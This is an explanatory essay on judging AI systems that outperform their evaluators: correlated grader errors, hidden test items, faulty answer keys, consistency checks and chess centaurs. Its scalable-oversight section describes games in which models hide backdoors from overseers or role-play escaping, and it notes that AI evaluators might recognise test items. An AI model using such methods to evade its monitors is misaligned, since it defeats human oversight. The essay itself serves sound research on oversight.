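*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The system wrote hundreds of proofs for each of the six problems, and two of its own models each graded every proof eight times. Official graders gave its entry 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

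The system's own graders had put the total at about 32. After the contest, Moshkov and colleagues had three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) grade the proofs, and their total was also about 32. The whole difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave each of those proofs one point out of seven, while the AI graders gave the two proofs about four points in total. This is a small error, and neither proof got the 16 perfect grades that the system required before it stopped searching. But the second panel repeated the first panel's mistake, so its agreement was no evidence that the total was right.

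Moshkov and colleagues also tested three Nemotron models as graders on 300 proofs, using the jury's grades as ground truth. Their percentages imply that 177 of the proofs were faulty. When a proof needed eight perfect grades out of eight to pass, the three models passed 56, 22 and 8 of the faulty ones. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of faulty proofs passed by all three would have been about 0.3. The actual number was two, and each of those proofs received 24 perfect grades out of 24. One had only a minor slip, but the other relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its answer.

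The jury also consists of AI models, and if it missed a flaw, the proof counted as correct. The graders may therefore have passed more faulty proofs than were counted. The pair of graders used in the contest was also so strict that it rejected 81% of the proofs the jury considered correct.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

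κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, they both choose the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they should agree on 65.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.097/0.347, or 0.28. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability a model assigns to each option instead of only its final choice.

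Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

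They then compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the researchers could not establish the cause. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions were multiple-choice, so the trend may not hold for today's models or for long proofs. If it does, the errors of AI judges on a panel will become more correlated as the judges improve, and adding a judge from another developer will help less than it used to. The Olympiad result fits this pattern, but it involves only two proofs.

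### Hidden items and planted errors

The most direct way to tie evaluation to ground truth is to use items whose answers the organiser knows and the evaluator doesn't. The organiser mixes these items into the evaluator's ordinary work, so that she can't give them special care, and counts her mistakes on them.

An evaluator who makes no mistakes on a sample may still fail on other items. If she fails on a share p of all items, the chance that she makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on her failure rate, which is roughly 3/n. With no failures in 300 checks, the limit is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without a failure. One failure in 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%.

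Only wrong items test for false acceptance. If 270 of the 300 items were correct, the evaluator had 30 chances to pass something wrong, and a perfect score shows only that she passes less than about 10% of wrong output. The calculation also assumes that the test items are a random sample of the work she will judge. An evaluator who caught every arithmetic slip in the test may still miss invented citations. An AI evaluator might also recognise test items and treat them differently.

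In a chain of assisted evaluation, evaluators can use hidden test items, such as invented quotations, to catch a bad assistant before it approves its successor. A test with 100 invented quotations has a 95% chance of exposing an assistant that accepts 3% of such quotations, but less than a 10% chance of exposing one that accepts only one in 1,000.

Organisers can also plant errors in real output, as the contractors did in the CriticGPT experiment. The organisers need to know only that the altered step is wrong, not whether the rest of the output is correct. They can then use the planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 16 that nobody planted. If she finds real errors at the same rate of 80%, there were 20 and four are left. But if real errors are harder to spot and she finds only 40%, there were 40 and 24 are left. People can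 plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and a model trained for approval may make the kinds they overlook.

### Weighting experts by their record

Known answers can also determine how much each expert's opinion should count. The best-known method is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It is meant for uncertain quantities, such as the failure rate of a valve. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. Typically ten or more of the questions are *seeds*, whose answers the organiser knows.

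Her weight is the product of two scores. *Calibration* measures how well her stated chances match what happened on the seeds. Over many seeds, the truth should fall below her low value 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above her high value 5% of the time. If the actual shares are s₁ to s₄ and the ideal ones are p₁ to p₄, the discrepancy over N seeds is

2N × the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

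The calibration score is the approximate probability, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would by chance show a discrepancy at least as large as the expert's. *Information* measures how narrow her ranges are. An expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

Here are two invented experts with ten seeds each.

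| | Truth below low value | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Above high value | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 97% |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.014 | 2 | 3% |

Ben gives narrower ranges than Anna, but half the true values fall outside them. If Anna thinks a valve has a 20% chance of failing within a year and Ben thinks 70%, a plain average gives 45%. The classical model gives 22% because it puts more weight on Anna's estimate.

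Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies that had used the method. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but they were tested on the same seeds used to set them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones but somewhat less well calibrated.

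Clemen (2008) had earlier found a weaker result by leaving out one seed at a time. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that leaving out single seeds biases the test against his method. With so few seeds, one answer can matter a great deal. If one of the true values in Anna's upper middle interval had fallen below her low value instead, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. An expert who does well on seeds, which are usually about things someone has already measured, may do worse on the questions people consult her about.

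### When the answer key is wrong

Known answers are useful only if they are right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects. The organisers accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

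Choosing questions that models fail also favours questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly. The models fail the remaining 95, and they also appear to fail all 50 faulty questions because their answers don't match the key. The error rate rises from 5% among the submissions to 34% among the 145 accepted questions.

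FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and human experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, Ríos (2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The benchmark's makers then ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

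The questions had already been revised once. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* explains that the April 2025 revision removed errors that the public had reported for a reward, along with questions that a web search could easily answer.

A later revision by Alibaba researchers went further. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 668 of the 2,500 questions sound as they stood, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answers, since some corrections changed only the accompanying explanation. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only set, and from 14% to 52% on questions whose wording or official answer had changed. The seven models in the published table stayed in essentially the same order, so the faults had distorted the models' scores more than their ranking.

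Some of that rise may come from how Zhai and colleagues looked for faults. They had AI models attempt each question eight times and used disagreement with the key as one sign of a fault, although human experts made the final decisions. This method is good at finding wrong keys that differ from the models' answers but poor at finding wrong keys that match them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a similar check on a high-school statistics exam. The researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly and found that two of the 25 official answers were wrong.

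Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, another language model checks whether each response matches the answer key.

Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. If a model is right on 95% of questions and 5% of the keys are wrong, about half of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key. On GPQA Diamond, where the best model is marked wrong on nine of 198 questions, five faulty keys could account for most of its apparent errors.

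### The items nobody can seed

Evaluators can use an item as a hidden test only if someone already knows its answer. Hidden tests therefore exclude the items on which an AI system outperforms everyone, which are the items where people most need help judging the system.

Suppose that nobody can solve 5% of the items a system works on. If its evaluator makes no mistakes on 300 items drawn from the other 95%, her failure rate on that kind of item is probably below 1%. But she could be wrong about all of the remaining 5%, so her overall failure rate could be as high as about 6%. Testing her on another thousand items that people can solve would barely lower that limit.

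For some tasks, an organiser can avoid this problem by relying on a formal proof, or by choosing the answer first and building the question from it, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors.

### Waiting for the outcome

Events can settle questions that no expert could answer in advance. If an AI system predicts next year's wheat harvest or the strength of a new alloy, people can compare the prediction with the actual harvest or test the alloy. If the measurement is sound, a mistake shared by the evaluators won't affect the result.

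Outcomes can take years, as with the transit system in Christiano and colleagues' example, and a developer who waited that long at every link would never finish the chain. Evaluators also need about 140 outcomes to measure an accuracy of around 90% to within five percentage points, and more if errors tend to occur together, as they would in harvest forecasts during a drought.

Even a clear outcome may not show where the mistake was. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that anyone can see whether a chess program won, but not which of its moves were bad. In other cases, nobody can observe the outcome. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicts further crimes, nobody finds out what he would have done if released. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, as when a city heeds a flood warning and the flood then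 does little damage.

### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Fluri and colleagues propose looking for contradictions instead. They choose related questions whose correct answers must satisfy some rule, even if nobody knows those answers. For instance, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

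They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player, which rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Yet across 200,000 such positions, these changes shifted Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. A beginner can see that at least one rating in each of those 180 or so pairs must be badly wrong, although she couldn't say which.

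Language models were inconsistent far more often. GPT-4's forecasts seriously broke the rule about opposite events in 11% of cases, and a more complicated rule about conditional probabilities in 59%. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Those models are now old, but the method doesn't require the model to be weaker than the tester.

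Passing these tests is weak evidence that a forecaster is reliable. One that gives every event a 50% chance never contradicts itself on opposite events or reworded questions, even though its forecasts carry no information. Developers could also train a model to pass particular tests without making it more reliable. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question as well, serious violations of the rule about opposite events fell from 11% to 3%, but serious inconsistencies between reworded versions of a question rose from 13% to 17%.

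The number of contradictions testers find also depends on how hard they look. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures with a search that evolved awkward chess positions as with random positions.

The same approach works on evaluators. If a judge accepts a proof but rejects it after someone renames the variables, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. But a judge can miss the same error in both versions, so consistent verdicts may still be wrong.

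### Auditing a random sample

Experts can check only some of an AI evaluator's judgments, and what they learn depends on how they choose them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, producing 1,395 proofs. An AI judge compared each proof with the one in a standard English edition and looked for errors. Two of the researchers, both with mathematical training, then checked some of its verdicts.

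| AI judge's verdict | Proofs | Checked by experts | Verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 29 | 29 | 3 |
| Valid, by a different route | about 370 | 18, chosen at random | 0 |
| Valid, by essentially the same route | 996 | none reported | unknown |

The experts confirmed 26 of the 29 reported errors. In the other three cases, the judge wrongly reported an omission because it had compared Claude's proof with a textbook proof that covered more than the proposition required. Checking every reported error shows how often the judge raised false alarms, but measuring how many errors it missed requires checking proofs that it passed.

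Eighteen proofs is a small sample for that purpose. The experts agreed with the judge on all of them, though they considered four borderline. By the same arithmetic as before, the judge could still have been wrong about as many as 15% of the proofs that took a different route, which is more than 50 proofs.

The 996 proofs by the same route may also contain errors. The judge accepted 64 of them without further analysis because they cited exactly the same earlier results as the textbook, but a proof can cite the right results and still misuse them. The judge was also told to pass a proof if it couldn't make a convincing case for an error. And the first AI check missed 11 of the 29 reported errors, which a second AI check for contradictions in the geometry then found.

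Li and colleagues report no errors from two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but that result comes from AI checks alone. A few undetected errors would hardly affect their main finding, that AI proofs rely more on definitions and axioms than human proofs do. The evidence that the proofs are correct is much weaker.

The experts also saw the judge's report on each proof before giving their own verdict, much like the experts in the Ramanujan Challenge, who consulted AI summaries. A better audit would give them a random 300 of the 996 unchecked proofs without the judge's comments. If they found no errors, the error rate among the 996 would probably be below 1%.

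## How large a capability gap can be bridged

Experts could audit the AI judge of Euclid's proofs because they could check the proofs themselves. When a system is ahead of every expert, people need to know how large its lead can be before judges can no longer evaluate it reliably. People can express the lead as a difference in accuracy, hours of expert work or Elo rating, and the same lead can look large in one unit and small in another.

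### Units for the gap

Accuracy is the easiest way to measure a capability gap, but differences in accuracy shrink as scores approach 100%. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and a model answers 95%, while on an easier set they score 98% and 99.6%. The gap falls from 15 percentage points to 1.6, even though the judge makes four times as many mistakes as the model on the first set and five times as many on the second.

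The unit "hours of expert work" is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the system can do. It has no upper limit, but it doesn't separate a task's length from its difficulty. A month's invoices take a bookkeeper days to process, though a colleague can easily check any one of them. The unit also measures the effort of producing work, and judging that work can take far less, as with Leike's conference papers.

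Elo ratings come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, with a draw counting as half a win. If she is D points ahead, her expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In the Elo system, a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, 400 points means 91%, and 800 points means 99%. The model's lead over the judge is almost the same on the two sets of questions above. If a question is won by whichever of them alone answers it correctly, and their errors are independent, the model leads by about 270 points on the harder set and 280 on the easier one. But a rating applies only to the contest it came from, so the model's lead at answering questions may be larger or smaller than its lead at judging the answers.

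### General ability and skill at judging

Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far cleverer at everything else. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents a rating model that allows for this. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually stronger system that tries to get past it. Each AI model in the experiments has one rating for general ability, one for its results as the overseer and one for its results as the system under oversight.

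They expect the curve linking general ability to skill at a game to be flat, then rising, then flat again. A player who can't follow the rules gains nothing from being slightly brighter, and a player who has mastered the game has nothing left to learn. If the rise starts at a general rating of g₁ and ends at g₂, skill between those points is

E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the skill level on the lower flat part, and the slope α is how much skill each extra point of general ability adds.

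Engels and colleagues checked the shape of the curve with a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always stops on 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the expected curve, levelling off once the models had found this strategy, though some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve.

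The overseer and the system have separate curves, so their gap in the game can differ from their gap in general ability. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability, but the game would give her a 300-point advantage over an equally able opponent. She is then only 100 points behind in the game and should win 36% of the time, instead of the 9% expected from a 400-point gap.

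### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then had up to 14 language models play four games against one another in both roles. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimate allows for a chain of intermediate overseers, which they call *nested scalable oversight*, and uses the number of links that works best.

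| Game | The overseer's job | Overseers with more general ability | Overseen systems with more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Do better | Do about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one secret enemy among the players | Do much better | Do better | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Say whether a program contains a hidden fault | Do slightly better | Do much better | 10.0% |
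| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Do better | Do about the same | 9.4% |

The percentage for debate isn't comparable with those for the other three games. A judge guessing at random would pick the right debater half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate therefore looks far safer than the others, although even the best arrangement of debates does hardly better than one judge guessing.

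The slopes are more encouraging for debate, because judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters gained no advantage over judges as theirs did. When both debaters become more able, the truth also has a more able defender. But the evidence comes from only four sets of 20 questions each, and judges hardly improved on one of them.

In Backdoor Code, the system's steep slope is less alarming than it looks because it mostly reflects skill at programming rather than skill at deceiving the overseer. More capable models produced more altered programs that met the game's technical requirements, but overseers caught those programs just as often as they caught weaker models' programs. The hidden faults were also simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

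The general ratings of the 14 models run from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. No two models were 400 points apart, so all four success rates depend on the fitted lines continuing straight beyond the data. The true rates would be lower if the overseers' skill levelled off first, and higher if the systems' skill did.

### When another link helps

A chain of assisted evaluation divides a large gap into smaller ones, but every link has to hold. Engels and colleagues' formula shows when the trade is worth making. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first judge and the final system, and let b be the judge's advantage over a system of equal general ability. If both slopes are 1, a chain of n equal links succeeds with probability

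[1 + 10^((G/n − b)/400)]^(−n).

With a gap of 400 points and a task that favours neither side (b = 0), a single judge succeeds 9% of the time. With one intermediate judge, each link spans 200 points and succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. The shorter links are easier, but not by enough to make up for needing two.

Now suppose b is 400. The advantage cancels the gap, and a single judge succeeds half the time. With two links, each judge is effectively 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. A third link raises each step's success rate to 82%, but all three steps succeed only 56% of the time.

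| General gap | Judge's advantage at equal ability | One link | Two links | Three links | Four links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 800 | 400 | 9% | 25% | 32% | 33% |

With equal slopes, then, a chain helps only if the judge would beat an equally able system more than half the time. Splitting the gap can reduce the system's lead at each link to almost nothing, but it can't raise the judge's chance of winning a link above what it would be against an equal. When the slopes differ, the best chain length depends on the size of the gap. In the three games where overseers gain more from general ability than the systems do, longer chains become worthwhile as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, two links are best for a middling gap and one for a large gap.

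A chain may be unsafe even when the task favours the judge. To succeed 95% of the time across 400 points with two links, the task would have to give the judge an advantage of about 830 points, enough to beat an equally able opponent more than 99 times in 100. A task that easy to judge is close to one with self-verifying answers.

### What the ratings leave out

Only models played these games. The researchers took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, so the ratings may reflect a pleasing style as well as ability. Human judges have no such rating, so the results don't show how much more capable than a doctor or a programmer a model could be before she failed to oversee it. The models also played their roles only because the researchers told them to. A model trained to defeat oversight might do better than expected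 from its general rating.

Engels and colleagues measured success rates in single contests and used them to calculate the success rates of chains. In their formula, one failure ends the chain, although people might discover the failure later and repair it. In the example with two links at 76%, an outside check that caught half the failures at each link in time would raise the chain's success rate from 58% to about 77%. The formula also treats the links as independent, although a system that wrongly passed one test would be the judge in the next.

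The formula also relies on the assumption that a system becomes a trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has won. Winning one game of Mafia identifies one player, whereas approving a model means relying on it for thousands of later decisions, most of which nobody has tested.

### A gap that opened in chess

Chess offers a longer record with real people. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) note in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that today's best engines, such as Stockfish, are far stronger than Deep Blue. In 1998 Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player consults an engine but chooses the moves. That choice is a kind of evaluation, because the player has to decide whether to accept the engine's advice.

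The best-known contest of this kind, a 2005 chess tournament, let entrants use any combination of people and computers. About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, and grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined for the main event. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both entries of Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, were eliminated early. Two amateurs using three computers won. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1,685 and 1,398. Grandmasters are usually rated 2,500 or more, so without computers the higher-rated amateur could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster.

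These amateurs beat grandmasters who also had computers, so a large gap in playing strength did not stop them from using engines well. But we can't tell from a tournament win what they did well. They might have been good at spotting engine errors, or at setting up the computers, dividing the time between them and knowing which program to trust in which position. Luck can also strongly affect who wins a knockout contest among many teams.

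Luck is a weaker explanation for the series as a whole. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-computer teams won each of eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although engines could already beat the best humans. Players said it was important to know what their engine did better and worse than they did.

### Choosing between two players' moves

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this choice. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with versions of Leela, which learned without human games. Whenever the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" program picked one of their suggestions. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish. The table shows the average scores when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

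| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Team with a chess engine as manager, searching briefly | 47.8% |
| The same, searching more deeply (best result) | 50.1% |
| Team with a manager trained only on the results of games | 54.4% |
| Team with a manager that could simulate how the game would continue | 79.9% |

Playing strength added little to the manager's judgement. The engine that searched most deeply would have scored 94% if it had played the moves itself, but as a manager it did barely better than a much weaker version. It probably valued each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, but Maia or Leela had to. The manager trained on results never saw the suggested moves. It learned which player to trust in which positions, and did better than the experts.

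Shoresh and Loewenstein then used stronger versions of Leela and a stronger opponent. Both the engine and the trained manager still improved on Leela alone when Leela was moderately stronger than Maia, but not when the gap was larger. Even then, the simulating manager continued to find moves where Maia could help, but managers without its foresight could not identify them.

The simulating manager's results overstate how much help was available, though. The manager could simulate the opponent's exact replies, an advantage no evaluator of a real system has, so it could choose moves that happened to work against that opponent. Someone who sees how two games will end can gain by choosing between them even if both players are equally good.

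The trained manager's success suggests that people could learn from a record of outcomes when to trust a stronger system, without matching its skill. But this learning takes many outcomes, and the benefit disappeared as the gap grew. The experiment also used programs in place of people. Maia imitates human moves, but nobody tested whether a human manager would choose better or worse.

### What people add to engines now

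Correspondence chess, where a game can last for months, allows players to use engines. Before engines were strong, the best players won often. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments are now drawn, and that organisers are trying a new way of scoring draws to separate the players.

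With so many draws, results can barely measure what the person adds. If one player drew 98% of her games against another and won the rest, she would score 51%, equivalent to a lead of only seven Elo points. In Engels and colleagues' terms, these players may have reached the upper flat part of the curve. Someone who always played her engine's first choice might score almost as well as someone who examined every move carefully.

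The correspondence champion Jon Edwards argues in American Chess Magazine (2023) that the best players still don't let their computers choose their moves, because engines don't make every position clear. He cites a bishop move in one of his own games that, he writes, computers and people had both missed because it seems to lose a piece even when an engine searches deeply.

One such move proves that engines have blind spots, but it doesn't prove that people can reliably find them. Measuring how reliably they do would require a record of every time a player overruled her engine, including when she was wrong, and a comparison with the same engine playing alone with the same computing time. Such comparisons are rare. Ciancarini and Pareschi examined 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated whether people and AI work better together, none of which involved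 language models.

### Lessons from AlphaZero

Judges could learn some of what a stronger system knows instead of relying on its advice. A group largely from Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. There was reason to hope that people could understand its ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found that many human chess concepts appear in the program's internal workings, although it had never seen a human game.

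Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have. AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for the continuation it preferred with those for worse continuations, and searched for a pattern that was stronger in the preferred one at every step. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the two lists at the same step, they wanted a list of weights v with

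v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

throughout, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Among the possible solutions, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most weights at zero. They also looked for patterns that AlphaZero's preferred continuation avoided, since a good plan may prevent something.

Schut and colleagues then applied two filters to the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, many of which may have been familiar ideas or patterns that applied to a single position. The second filter kept concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's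 games than from human games, and removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, without any explanation in words. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
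|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. It improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but a cruder test that only counts rises and falls is less decisive. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves than usual.

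In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. The grandmaster knew about provoking weaknesses but had missed what this one made possible.

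Such misses can be failures of judgement as well as imagination. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes grandmasters who often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. An evaluator makes the same mistake when she rejects a correct answer because it breaks a familiar rule, and lessons like these might help her avoid it.

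The experiment didn't test whether the lessons help people catch AlphaZero's errors. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who adopted one of the program's mistakes would have scored higher for it. Teaching judges to think like the system they judge could make them accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Their errors would then correlate more with the system's, when a panel needs them to correlate less.

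In a direct test, researchers would show the grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in new positions, including some moves that a much stronger engine identifies as serious mistakes. They would count how many good and bad moves the grandmasters accepted before and after the lessons. A control group could study ordinary grandmaster games for the same length of time.
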